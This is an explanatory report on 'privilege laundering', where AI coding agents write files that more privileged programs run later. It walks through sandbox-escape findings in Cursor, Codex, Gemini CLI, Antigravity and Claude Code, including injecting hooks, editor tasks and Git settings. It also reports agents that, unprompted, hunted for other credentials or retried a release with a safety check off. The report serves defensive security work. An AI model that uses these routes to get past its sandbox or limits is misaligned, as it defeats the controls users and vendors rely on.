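# Privilege laundering: delayed and indirect execution by AI agents

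## Background: what an agent may do, and what runs its work later

Privilege laundering is a security problem in which an AI agent causes an action that its own permissions forbid. The agent writes something, such as a file, a scheduled task or a note for a later session, and a program or person with more authority then runs it or acts on it. Much of the public evidence concerns coding agents, which read, edit and run software on a developer's behalf. Understanding that evidence requires knowing where a program's authority comes from, how developers limit their agents, and which everyday features of a developer's machine run files that somebody else wrote.

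### Accounts and inherited authority

On Linux and similar systems, a program's permissions depend mainly on the user account it runs under. Each person who uses the machine has an account, and so do many background services. One account, root, can normally read and change everything.

Every running program, or process, carries numbers that tie it to an account. The Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* entry lists several. The most important here is the effective user ID, which the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses to determine the process's permissions over shared resources. For files, Linux uses a separate number that normally has the same value. When one process starts another, the child receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs. If a developer's editor starts a test program that then starts a script, the script runs with the developer's authority, although nobody decided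 that it should. The main exceptions are set-user-ID programs, which can take on the authority of the account that owns them.

A program gets its authority from whoever starts it, and hardly any from whoever wrote it. If Alice's editor runs a script that Bob wrote, the script can do whatever Alice can do. Security researchers call this ambient authority. A process gets its permissions from the user it runs as, and can use a permission without specifying which one.

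Safeguards also need to protect both confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality means keeping secrets, such as passwords and login keys, away from those who should not see them. Integrity means preventing unauthorised changes to the things that people and programs rely on, above all the files that programs run. A safeguard for one may do little for the other. For example, a process that cannot read a password file may still be able to rewrite a script that will be run the next morning by a process that can. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* similarly warns that a compromised coding agent could send out login keys if its network access were not limited, and could escape its confinement and gain network access if its file access were not limited. Privilege laundering is primarily a failure of integrity, though it may well lead to a loss of secrets.

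### A coding agent and its three limits

A language model only produces text. The software that makes it an agent is called the harness, which builds the model's context, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. The harness gives the model the user's request and some relevant files. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to edit a file or run a command. The harness checks the call, carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

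*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) divides agent systems into the model's own abilities, the harness's infrastructure, and the code that agents create, run, revise, keep and share as they work. Privilege laundering starts in the third part, which the paper describes as relatively underexplored and which includes tests, temporary tools, workflows and reusable skills. In this report, "artifact" means anything an agent leaves behind that something else may later use, whether or not it is code.

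Developers usually limit an agent in three ways. One is permission rules, which list the tools and commands the harness should allow, refuse or ask about. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness applies these rules before a tool runs. For a shell command, it must rely on the command's text, which may not reliably show what the command will do.

Approval prompts stop the agent and ask a person to decide, so they depend on that person paying attention. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of them. Claude Code can instead send many of these decisions to a classifier, a separate model that reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that this would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. It also describes a test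 in which Anthropic inserted one clearly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid developers. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, while the classifier would have blocked 89% of such commands. Approvals can also persist long after they are given. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and identifies a design in which a single approval carries forward and the bundled scripts may run with the user's local privileges.

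A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces on a running process, limiting what it can read, write, run or reach over the network. This enforcement does not depend on anyone reading a command correctly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval.

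A sandbox often covers only part of an agent. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off by default. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, but the agent's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and several helper programs run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials unless the user protects them, but it can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added.

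A child process inherits its parent's sandbox limits, much as it inherits the parent's user ID, but a file does not carry the limits of the process that wrote it. If a sandboxed command starts a script, the script runs in the sandbox too. If the command only saves the script, and the user's editor starts it ten minutes later, the script is a child of the editor and runs with the editor's permissions. The script can gain authority this way without anyone becoming root. The agent's command and the editor may run under the same account, and the extra authority comes only from running outside the sandbox.

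### Why nobody can simply forbid the writing

Coding agents have to write files that other programs will run, so forbidding this is not a workable remedy. To fix a bug, for example, an agent has to change source code that the developer will then test, build and release.

Vendors therefore let agents write fairly freely inside the project folder. In its standard preset, Codex edits files and runs commands there automatically, but asks before editing elsewhere or using the network. Claude Code's auto mode allows file edits inside the project without running the classifier on them. Anthropic chose this for speed and because developers can review the edits through version control, which records every change to a project. This is sensible for most source code, but it assumes that somebody reviews a change before anything runs it. On a developer's machine, a local program may run a new file almost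 immediately.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes the resulting gap by separating what the agent process can run, what files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox may enforce the limits on running and writing perfectly and still leave the later use of the files uncontrolled. It reports seven findings in four coding tools (Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity), across which the agent almost never had to break the sandbox directly. The vendors had fixed five of the seven by publication in July 2026, and it lists no patch for the other two, both in Google's Antigravity.

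Vendors protect some files inside the writable area. Anthropic's sandbox blocks changes to shell start-up files, editor settings folders, Git hooks and the harness's own settings, because a command that could edit them might grant itself permissions or add code that runs outside the sandbox. Codex makes the project's Git data and its own configuration folders read-only. This seems clearly worth doing, but it works only for files that an agent seldom has a good reason to change. A build script also runs automatically, but the user may have asked the agent to update it.

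### What runs files later

None of the mechanisms that take up an agent's files is exotic. Developers rely on most of them every day:

- Scheduled jobs run a program at a set time. On Unix-like systems the usual scheduler is cron, which reads a file of jobs and times.
- Shell start-up files are scripts that the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, runs whenever a user opens a terminal or logs in remotely.
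- Repository hooks are scripts that Git, the most common version control program, runs by itself at certain moments, for example when a developer records a change.
- Editor tasks are commands that a code editor loads from the project's settings, so that it can test or launch the project. Editors also start helper programs of their own, some of which scan the project as soon as it opens.
- Build scripts turn source code into a working program. They may fetch components, compile the code and run its tests, usually under the account of the developer who started them.
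- Automated pipelines do similar work on a server. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, someone merges it into the main version, and the pipeline then builds the result and perhaps publishes it, using credentials that the contributor may not have.

Attackers used some of these mechanisms long before AI agents could write the files. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017) covers scheduled jobs in general, *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019) covers cron, and *Event Triggered Execution* (January 2020) covers shell start-up files. The catalogue lists these techniques under both persistence, which means keeping access to a machine, and privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions. The two overlap because a feature that runs an intruder's code again may run it with higher permissions, as when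 a scheduled job runs under an account with more rights than the intruder has. A scheduled job can also make the intruder's program appear to be run by a trusted system process.

The writer may need little authority, as the recorded cases show. Changing system-wide start-up files typically requires root, but changing a user's own start-up files requires only that user's account. RotaJakiro, malware in MITRE's catalogue, adds itself to a user's start-up file when it lacks root. Exaramel for Linux, also malware in the catalogue, uses cron in the same situation.

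When malware edits a start-up file, the edit is itself a sign of trouble, but an agent may edit an editor task or build script as part of ordinary work. MITRE advises letting only certain administrators change start-up files. That advice is harder to apply to tasks and scripts that people routinely change and now ask agents to change for them. Cohen and colleagues point out that developers have long assumed that humans write a project's configuration and that someone reviews it in the usual way. Agents weaken both assumptions.

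### Three causes

An agent may write the same file for different reasons. One is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads. A coding agent reads a lot of material, including documentation, bug reports, web pages and the code of third-party packages. The model receives all of this as text alongside the user's request, and it may follow the hidden instructions.

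Another is that the agent works around an obstacle on its own initiative. Nobody has attacked it, and it may be trying to help. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and files for other credentials it could use. In another, a safety check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. OpenAI plausibly suggests that training and instructions that optimise an agent to complete the user's task also create pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. Such an agent might use a file that runs later simply because it works.

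The remaining cause is accident. The agent may mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or add a reasonable-looking line to a script without realising that a program with more privileges runs that script every night.

The fourth entry on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model that pursues its own goal. In March 2026 the company wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Such a model would also be acting on its own initiative, so it belongs with the workarounds here. But the difference in motive matters for testing, because a model with its own goal might hide what it is doing, while an overeager one generally has no reason to.

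Cron will run the job whatever the cause, but the cause greatly affects which defences help. Scanning what an agent reads for hidden instructions can catch prompt injection, and by mid-2026 the defences as a whole had become fairly strong against it. Willison relays results from Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. He wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any classifier could catch a malicious package whose harmful step looks like normal set-up.

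When an agent is overeager, there is no hostile text to detect. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and the full system let 17% through. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for an action the user had never mentioned.

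## What counts as privilege laundering

The phrase "privilege laundering" has no settled definition. NHIMG's *Privilege Laundering*, an online entry for people who manage the accounts that software uses, describes a hidden expansion of access, in which an identity that appears to have narrow permissions gains broader ones from the tools or roles it works through. The entry says some teams keep the term for indirect escalation, while others apply it to any hidden permission a program inherits. One of its examples is a backup account that can fetch stored secrets because of the role of the cloud machine it runs on. Nobody in that example writes anything for another program to run, so the entry also covers some plain misconfigurations.

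Researchers also use "laundering" for related failures in which something looks better authorised than it is. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) uses it for actions that go beyond what a person approved. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) and *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) use it for false authority that arises in an agent's memory.

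### A working definition

An AI agent launders privilege when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The agent lacks the authority to cause a certain effect.
2. The agent produces an artifact that its permissions let it produce.
3. A later executor, meaning a program, person or session that does have the authority, runs or obeys the artifact and so causes the effect.
4. Nobody entitled to grant the effect makes a fresh decision that covers it.

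Suppose an agent is allowed to edit the files in one project folder and nothing else. The folder contains a maintenance script that a scheduled job runs every night under an administrator's account. While tidying the project, the agent adds a step to the script to delete old files from a system folder. The agent does not have permission to delete those files itself. That night, the job runs as usual and deletes them, even though the agent edited only files in its own folder.

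If any one of the conditions were missing, this would not be privilege laundering. If the agent could already delete files from the system folder, it would gain nothing by going through the nightly job. The deletion might still be a bad mistake, but the agent would have made it within its own permissions. If the agent had no right to edit the script and got around a write protection to do so, the protection failed and somebody should repair it. If no job ever ran the script, or if the job ran it under the same limits as the agent, the new step could not touch the system folder, but it would still be a hazard because somebody might later schedule the script with more authority. If the administrator read the new step and chose to keep it, the deletion would be the administrator's own decision.

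A decision is fresh if somebody makes it about the particular artifact or effect in question. The administrator once decided to schedule the script, but that decision concerned what the script did at the time. Whether a decision covers an effect depends on how specific it was. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes giving an agent a tool from authorising a particular use of it. Letting a support agent issue refunds does not settle whether it may send a given amount to a given account. The paper audits three widely used agent frameworks and finds that, by default, all of them control which tools an agent has, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. Similarly, a decision to "run the maintenance script every night" covers a script and a schedule, but does little to authorise deleting system files.

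Computer scientists use "authority" in more than one way. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish it from permission. A program's permissions determine what it may do to the objects it can access directly, while its authority includes every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. If Alice may read a system file and sends copies to Bob, who may not read it, Bob has the authority to read the file without having permission. Karp (2026) gives a more familiar example in a discussion-group post. Someone who may call a service that updates a database in response has the authority to make that update.

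In that sense, the agent in the example has some authority over the system folder through the nightly job. The working definition instead concerns granted authority, which is what somebody with the right to decide has let the agent do. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, privilege laundering happens when an agent's authority exceeds its permissions and nobody decided that it should.

### Hardy's compiler

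Programs were lending out their authority by mistake long before there were AI agents. The best-known case comes from the engineer Norm Hardy, who described it in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He calls it a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went as follows:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.
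2. Staff changed the compiler so that it also collected statistics, which it wrote to a file in the system directory. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a licence to write to files in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
4. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for the directory and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

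Hardy considers several repairs and finds problems with all of them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added one. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to state whether it was using its own authority or the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two choices. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators.

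According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The user supplied only a file name, and the compiler supplied the right to write. A name identifies a file but not whose authority should apply to it. When names and rights are passed separately, a program that works for two parties can combine a name from one with a right from the other, even if every component follows its rules. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that identifies an object and grants a right to use it.

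A program in the compiler's position is now called a confused deputy. It has authority that somebody else lacks, and that person leads it to use the authority on their behalf. The nightly job is a confused deputy too, and it may have a similar history. Hardy points out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the licence. The nightly job was safe while only administrators could edit the project folder, and became unsafe when somebody gave an agent write access, even if nobody changed the job.

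Hardy's user chose which file the compiler would write to, whereas the agent controls the contents of a script that the nightly job always runs. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) describes a close relative called a value attack, in which a trusted program always writes to the same protected location but takes the value from somewhere an attacker can change. The paper shows that its model of capabilities blocks attacks like the one on Hardy's compiler but not value attacks, because the trusted program already holds the right it needs. Hardy's story explains well how one party can borrow another's authority, but a fix that dealt only with file names would not protect the nightly job.

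### The condition in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a short formal condition for a confused deputy. It applies when an agent's action reaches some resource:

(s_user, s_target) ∉ R and (s_agent, s_target) ∈ R

The symbols mean the following:

- Each s is a "source", the framework's word for anything that produces information, such as a user, a file, a tool, a database or the agent itself. Here s_user is the user who started the task, s_agent is the agent, and s_target is the resource that the action reaches.
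- R is the set of permissions, written as pairs. If the pair (a, b) is in R, then a may access or influence b.
- The sign ∈ means "is in", and ∉ means "is not in".

The user therefore has no permission for the resource, but the agent does. The framework also requires that s_user ∈ S_auth,t, where S_auth,t is the set of sources the system has authenticated at step t, so the failure is not one of mistaken identity. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers the request.

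The agent in that example is the deputy. In privilege laundering it is usually the one that lacks permission, so each role has to move along by one place:

(s_agent, s_target) ∉ R and (s_executor, s_target) ∈ R

This describes the permissions in the nightly-script example correctly, but it leaves out the cause. The permissions are the same every night, whether or not the agent has changed the script. The framework also assumes an agent works in turns, with each action finishing and returning a result before the next begins. A job that runs hours after the agent has stopped breaks that assumption.

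*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) includes the causal link: a user lacks a privilege that a deputy has, and the deputy exercises it because of a request from the user. The model also allows a later step to be run by something that does not yet exist when the earlier step ends. This fits the example, because the process that will run the script at night has not started when the agent edits it in the afternoon.

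*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) treats delay as a longer chain of causes, not as a separate kind of attack. Let C(e) be everything an event e has the authority to do. If e leads to a further event e′ in the ordinary way, then C(e′) ⊆ C(e), so authority may shrink or stay the same but not grow. If an event has several causes, it may use only the authority that all of them share.

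The nightly run has two causes, the administrator's schedule and the agent's edit. The schedule carries the administrator's authority, while the edit carries authority over the project folder alone. Gallo's rule limits the job to the authority they share, so it could tidy the project but not delete anything from the system folder. Any larger authority would need its own explicit, authorised event, which corresponds closely to the fresh decision in the working definition.

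Gallo proves that a system following this rule cannot contain a confused deputy. The proof is short, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The system must represent every relevant cause of a protected effect and check each effect against C(e). An ordinary scheduler does neither. It starts the job under the administrator's account, as if the chain of causes began there. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) calls this re-rooting an effect in a new chain, and notes that a system can strictly control who may start a chain and still lose track of the request that triggered it.

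Some influence is harmless. Rajani and colleagues say that a protected item is safe from confused deputies if an attacker's code makes no difference to its final value, or if the attacker could have written that value directly. For example, the agent's edit changed nothing if the nightly job was going to delete the same files anyway. They also exempt code that its owner has marked as endorsed, meaning that the owner deliberately lets it act on somebody else's behalf. Their example is a compiler that charges users by the job. The user's source code legitimately affects the billing file, but the compiler calculates the charge. An agent that adds files to a project may likewise make the nightly backup larger without laundering privilege.

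### Neighbouring problems

A direct exploit uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's rules forbid. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a user with few permissions who exploits a bug in a program or the kernel to gain another user's access, or root's. A sandbox break is a similar failure of the boundary around a process. Privilege laundering needs no such flaw. Miller and Shapiro observe that a solitaire game on an ordinary computer could read the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules, and they locate the fault in the rules themselves. Vendors may still treat a laundering route as a vulnerability and patch it, as they did with most of the findings by Cohen and colleagues. Even if the sandbox worked, they can change what the later executor trusts.

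An agent can also persist without gaining authority, for instance by scheduling a job that runs tomorrow with the agent's own permissions and limits. This changes if the agent's permissions expire before the job runs. Suppose a user gives an agent access to a database for one afternoon, and the agent leaves behind a job that changes the database a week later. The agent had the authority when it wrote the job but not when the job ran. It makes more sense to judge authority when the change happens, because otherwise an expiry date would do very little to limit the agent. On that view, the job is laundering if it runs with access the agent no longer has.

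In a race between check and use, a program checks a file and then opens it, but somebody changes the file in between, so the check is out of date. The gap may last only a fraction of a second. The nightly script, by contrast, may never have been checked. The two problems can still occur together. If the administrator reads the script at noon and the agent edits it at three, the administrator has not checked the version that runs at midnight.

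A supply-chain attack tampers with something that other people use and trust, such as a software package. It does not need an agent, but a tampered package might contain hidden instructions that lead an agent to edit the nightly script. The supply-chain attack is then the cause of the edit, and privilege laundering is how the edit takes effect with an administrator's authority.

Privilege laundering is hardest to distinguish from legitimate delegation, because useful services, such as Karp's database service, constantly do things that their users could not do directly. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues tried to find where this goes wrong on Android phones, where users grant permissions to each app separately. By their definition, permission re-delegation occurs when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it, and the user is not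 involved. For instance, the phone's settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a message from its own buttons, but it would accept the same message from any other app.

That failure occurred because the developers had accidentally exposed an internal function. Felt and colleagues identify two other causes. A developer may deliberately offer a function to other apps, and an attacker may then call it in a situation the developer did not expect. Or a developer may try to offer a restricted version of a permission and get the restrictions wrong. The researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that 37% were at risk because they had both notable permissions and a component that other apps could call. They built working attacks on 15 vulnerabilities in five of the phone's 16 core apps. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of them.

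A user who grants a permission to one app on an Android phone has not decided to grant it to every app that can send that app a message. The same reasoning applies to the nightly job, unless the administrator knows that the agent can edit the script and deliberately has the job run whatever the agent puts there. This would probably be unwise, but it would be delegation, because the administrator would in effect have granted the agent an administrator's authority.

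The decision also has to come from somebody with the right to make it. Ji and colleagues describe collusion, in which two apps knowingly combine their permissions. One app reads the user's login details, and the other, which has internet access, sends them out. Two agents could do something similar through a shared folder. The second agent would knowingly send the login details, but its choice would not count as the required decision because nobody had authorized it to send them anywhere.

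### Hard cases

Suppose the administrator asked the agent to write a script that deletes old log files every night, and it did. This is not laundering, even though the agent could not have deleted the files itself, because the request covers the deletion. It would be laundering if the script also deleted configuration backups, which the request did not cover. It would also be laundering if the request came from a developer with no right to delete system files, because the developer could not grant a permission they did not have. That last case is close to the salary example, except that the request passes through an agent and a scheduled job before it reaches anything with enough authority.

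Suppose next that nobody asked for the script, but the administrator read it carefully before the job ran, which counts as an endorsement. If the administrator missed a harmful line that was plainly there, this is a failed review rather than privilege laundering, because a person with the right to decide did decide on that text. But the endorsement covers only what the text determines. If the script loads a second file that the agent can still edit, the administrator has not approved what that file will contain when the job runs.

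The case is less clear if the administrator read only a summary. If the agent described its change as "clears out old logs", and this is accurate and complete, the approval covers the change about as well as a full reading would. If the script also alters user accounts, the approval does not cover that alteration, which meets all four conditions. One script can therefore contain both an authorised effect and a laundered one. If the summary is vague, such as "general maintenance", it is harder to tell how much the approval covers. It seems reasonable to include what an administrator would ordinarily expect of maintenance and nothing more unusual, but people will disagree about particular cases. Summaries by the agent deserve particular caution, because the agent supplies both the script and the administrator's grounds for trusting it.

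Finally, the case still counts if the agent edited the script without knowing that the nightly job existed, because none of the four conditions depends on what the agent knew.

### Whether intent should matter

Some readers will find that last result odd, because "laundering" suggests concealment and an agent with no information about the nightly job is not concealing anything. Established security definitions also tend to involve an adversary. MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, for example, covers techniques that adversaries use. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any agent action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, but they assume that agents do this only when an outsider's input prompts them.

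That assumption helps Ji and colleagues limit the scope of their defence, but it would exclude too much here because it leaves out an agent that works around an obstacle unprompted. Their definition also differs from the working one because it tests whether an action is necessary, so an unnecessary action counts as escalation even if the agent has every right to take it. If the user asked for a change to the maintenance script, however, the definition may find no escalation, since the edit could be necessary and the job's later run is not an agent action.

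Other recent work doesn't assume an attacker. Wang's test scenarios involve neither a malicious model nor injected instructions, and Cerruti and colleagues study failures that arise from an agent's own records. Mellafe Zuvic does assume an attacker, but argues that a permission check should return the same result whether a harmful call comes from injected text or from a model that somebody tampered with during training. This argument extends to accidents, since the administrator would have to repair the nightly job in the same way.

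A test of intent would also be hard to apply. Logs can show what an agent wrote and when the job ran, but often not why the agent wrote it. It is not even obvious which intention should count, since an overeager agent may deliberately use the nightly job to get past a restriction while trying to help its user and intending no harm.

For these reasons, it is better to leave intent out of the definition. However, this means that a count of laundering incidents alone is weak evidence of how often agents evade their limits on purpose. Investigators should therefore separately record the apparent cause of each incident and the strength of the evidence for it.

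## Files that trusted programs run later

The nightly job has close counterparts in several widely used coding tools, and security companies published many of them in 2026.

A sandbox can limit what an agent's process runs and writes, but not what other programs later do with the files it wrote. Cohen and colleagues call this remaining layer "host trust", and it depends on which programs a developer has installed. A Python extension may look through the project for a copy of Python to use, and a Git extension may scan the project for changes. The agent's vendor did not write most of these programs and may not know which ones are installed.

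### Why a limit on writing is not enough

It is tempting to conclude that an agent cannot affect the rest of the machine if it can write only inside the project. That conclusion needs several further premises:

1. The limit covers every way the agent can write a file.
2. Files in the project have no effect until somebody has reviewed them and chosen to run them.
3. Any program that runs those files works under the agent's limits.
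4. No program outside the sandbox will carry out the agent's requests directly.

The limit on writing may cover less than it seems to. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The experiments found that access checks are in individual tools rather than in the agent's process as a whole, so a write that the file-editing tool refuses can go through the shell instead. This follows from the agents' design, so a vendor couldn't fix it by patching a single bug. A sandbox around the shell should stop such writes from reaching outside the project if the user has turned it on.

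The next two premises often fail as well, because editors and their extensions act on many project files automatically and outside the sandbox.

An agent can use project files to get around its limits only if the files run without proper review and the program running them has more authority than the agent. Properly reviewing every file first would make that extra authority matter much less, and running the files under the agent's limits would protect the rest of the machine even if they ran automatically. Developers' computers commonly lack both safeguards.

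The last premise fails because developers' machines run background services that accept requests from other programs. If the agent can contact one of these services, the service may be able to write to places the agent cannot, and this doesn't require a project file.

### Seven findings in four tools

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel tested the four tools over several months. They work for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents. The table summarizes each finding. A Python virtual environment is a project's private copy of Python and its packages, and a hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a certain event, such as the end of an agent's turn.

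| Tool | What the agent could change or use | What acted outside the agent's limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Sandbox rules that allowed whatever they did not forbid | macOS features that the rules had missed | No patch reported |
| Antigravity | An editor task file | The editor's task runner | No patch reported |
| Cursor | The Python program in a virtual environment | The Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
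| Cursor | Git settings outside the path that the rules protected | The Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | A Git command on a list of safe commands | Git, through side effects of the command | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI | Requests to Docker Desktop | Docker's background service | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 only |

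Public vulnerability records, which give each disclosed flaw a CVE number, confirm several of the fixes. For example, Debian's *CVE-2026-73217* covers the Python flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) covers the hooks. Pillar's overview overstates the response to the Docker finding by listing it as fixed. According to *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026), the detailed account of that finding, only Cursor changed its product in response.

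Pillar groups the findings into four kinds of failure, one of which is relying on a list of forbidden actions. Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything by default and blocked particular operations. Such a list is safe only if its writers have thought of every service and every way of launching a program that the operating system offers. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with sensitive files. An agent makes the gaps easier to find because it can try something else when an action fails. Pillar recommends a sandbox that denies everything by default and allows only what the agent needs.

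Another failure is to treat project settings as harmless data when a program will run them as code. The editor tasks, the hooks, the virtual environment and the Git settings are all examples. Cursor had already dealt with one such flaw in February 2026. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), versions before 2.5 let an agent write to poorly protected Git settings, which Git would later run outside the sandbox without any user action. Pillar's finding also involved Git settings, but the sandbox protected them only at their usual path, and Git accepted them from elsewhere.

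The Codex finding shows the weakness of approving commands by name. Codex had a list of commands treated as safe enough to run without asking, including a Git command that normally just displays information. But many Git commands can also write files or start other programs, depending on their arguments and the project's settings. A reliable rule therefore has to be based on the whole command, where it runs and what effects it might have. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and paid Pillar for the report.

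The remaining failure is to leave a powerful local service within the agent's reach, as in the Docker case.

Only some of the seven findings are privilege laundering in the strict sense. The clearest examples are the editor task, the hooks and the virtual environment, where the agent wrote a file it was allowed to write and another program later ran it. The Git settings are a borderline case because the sandbox was supposed to protect them. The gaps in Antigravity's rules and in Codex's command list look more like ordinary failures of a permission check. Pillar's general claim that agents rarely had to break the sandbox directly is still fair.

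### The dispute over severity

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid security vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it judged them difficult to exploit. It said that exploiting the finding about sandbox rules would require an attacker to deceive the user, or the user to trust a repository that contained hidden instructions. Google also praised both reports for their exceptional quality.

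The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is exactly the everyday risk that coding agents introduce.

The difficulty of an attack is a good reason to fix other problems first, but a weaker reason to leave the handoff as it is. A severity rating can reasonably reflect how much an attacker must arrange, and recent models do resist many injection attempts. But developers open other people's repositories all the time, so this condition rules out few attacks. Google's explanation also considers only attackers, and an overeager agent might write an editor task to get around a restriction without a poisoned repository.

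Pillar sells a product that records what an agent wrote, which program outside the sandbox read it, and whether that program then ran anything. Its report recommends that companies monitor these handoffs. In November 2026 Pillar announced that Vanta, which sells compliance software, would acquire it. Given Pillar's commercial interest, readers should probably be cautious about its broader predictions, such as its claim that thousands more flaws will follow. The individual findings are better supported, because the vendors confirmed most of them by issuing fixes, paying for reports or accepting them as valid.

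### A settings file that did not exist yet

Cursor's sandbox protected Git settings at one path but not at another. Claude Code's sandbox protected a particular file but not the place where that file would go.

The flaw, CVE-2026-25725, affected Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. The sandbox uses bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process its own view of the file system and can make parts of it read-only. When the sandbox started, Claude Code checked whether the project had a certain settings file. The sandbox made the file read-only if it existed, but otherwise left the folder where it would have been writable.

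A command inside the sandbox could therefore create the missing file and put hooks in it. OSV's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) explains that those hooks would run with host privileges when the user restarted Claude Code. The same program would then run the hooks in a new session, outside the sandbox.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber point out in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind* that the file does not exist by default, so most projects were unprotected. Users who had configured a project were safer than those who had not. The researchers reported the flaw to Anthropic on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.2 on 21 January.

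They suggest several ways to prevent this kind of mistake. The sandbox can protect the settings path whether or not a file exists there, for instance by creating an empty placeholder file, or it can make the whole settings folder read-only. When the program starts, it can also reject settings created during a sandboxed session, or ask the user before running hooks from a new file. These start-up checks are a useful backup because they may still work if the sandbox's designers have overlooked a way to write the file.

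Under the working definition, this is privilege laundering and not simply a sandbox break, because the command did not bypass a write protection. Anthropic had plainly meant to protect those settings, but no protection covered the missing file, so the permissions in force let the agent create it.

### Configuration-based escapes

Kalendarov and his co-authors work for Cymulate, a company that simulates attacks so that customers can test their defences. They found a similar pattern in tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and call it configuration-based sandbox escape. In this pattern, a process inside the sandbox changes files that the agent's own software will later load or run outside it. The escape has three ingredients:

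- The software loads the settings automatically when it starts.
- The settings control something that matters for security, such as which commands run or whether the sandbox is on.
- A process inside the sandbox can write to the settings.

Removing any one of these would close the route, but the first two are useful features. Developers want a project's settings to load automatically, and a settings file that could not change the agent's behaviour would be of little use. Vendors are therefore most likely to remove the third.

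Gemini CLI's sandbox let the agent write to the user's main settings folder, so one change could affect every project the user later opened. Cymulate reported this to Google in January 2026, and Google had not released a fix when Cymulate published its findings on 7 April.

The Codex case resembles the Claude Code case. Cymulate found that if a project had no configuration folder, an agent could create one without the user's approval. OpenAI closed the report as informational, saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that configuration changes required approval. Cymulate replied that injection was only one way to start the process, and that no approval prompt appeared when the folder was missing. OpenAI did not answer, and as of 7 April it had not released a fix. Codex's documentation describes its configuration folders as read-only, but the dispute concerned projects without one.

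Kalendarov and colleagues have the stronger argument. A company can reasonably exclude prompt injection from the reports it pays for, since no vendor can promise that a model will never follow hidden instructions. But a sandbox exists largely to limit the damage when a model does follow them, so it should hold whether an attack, a mistake or the agent's own initiative led to the write.

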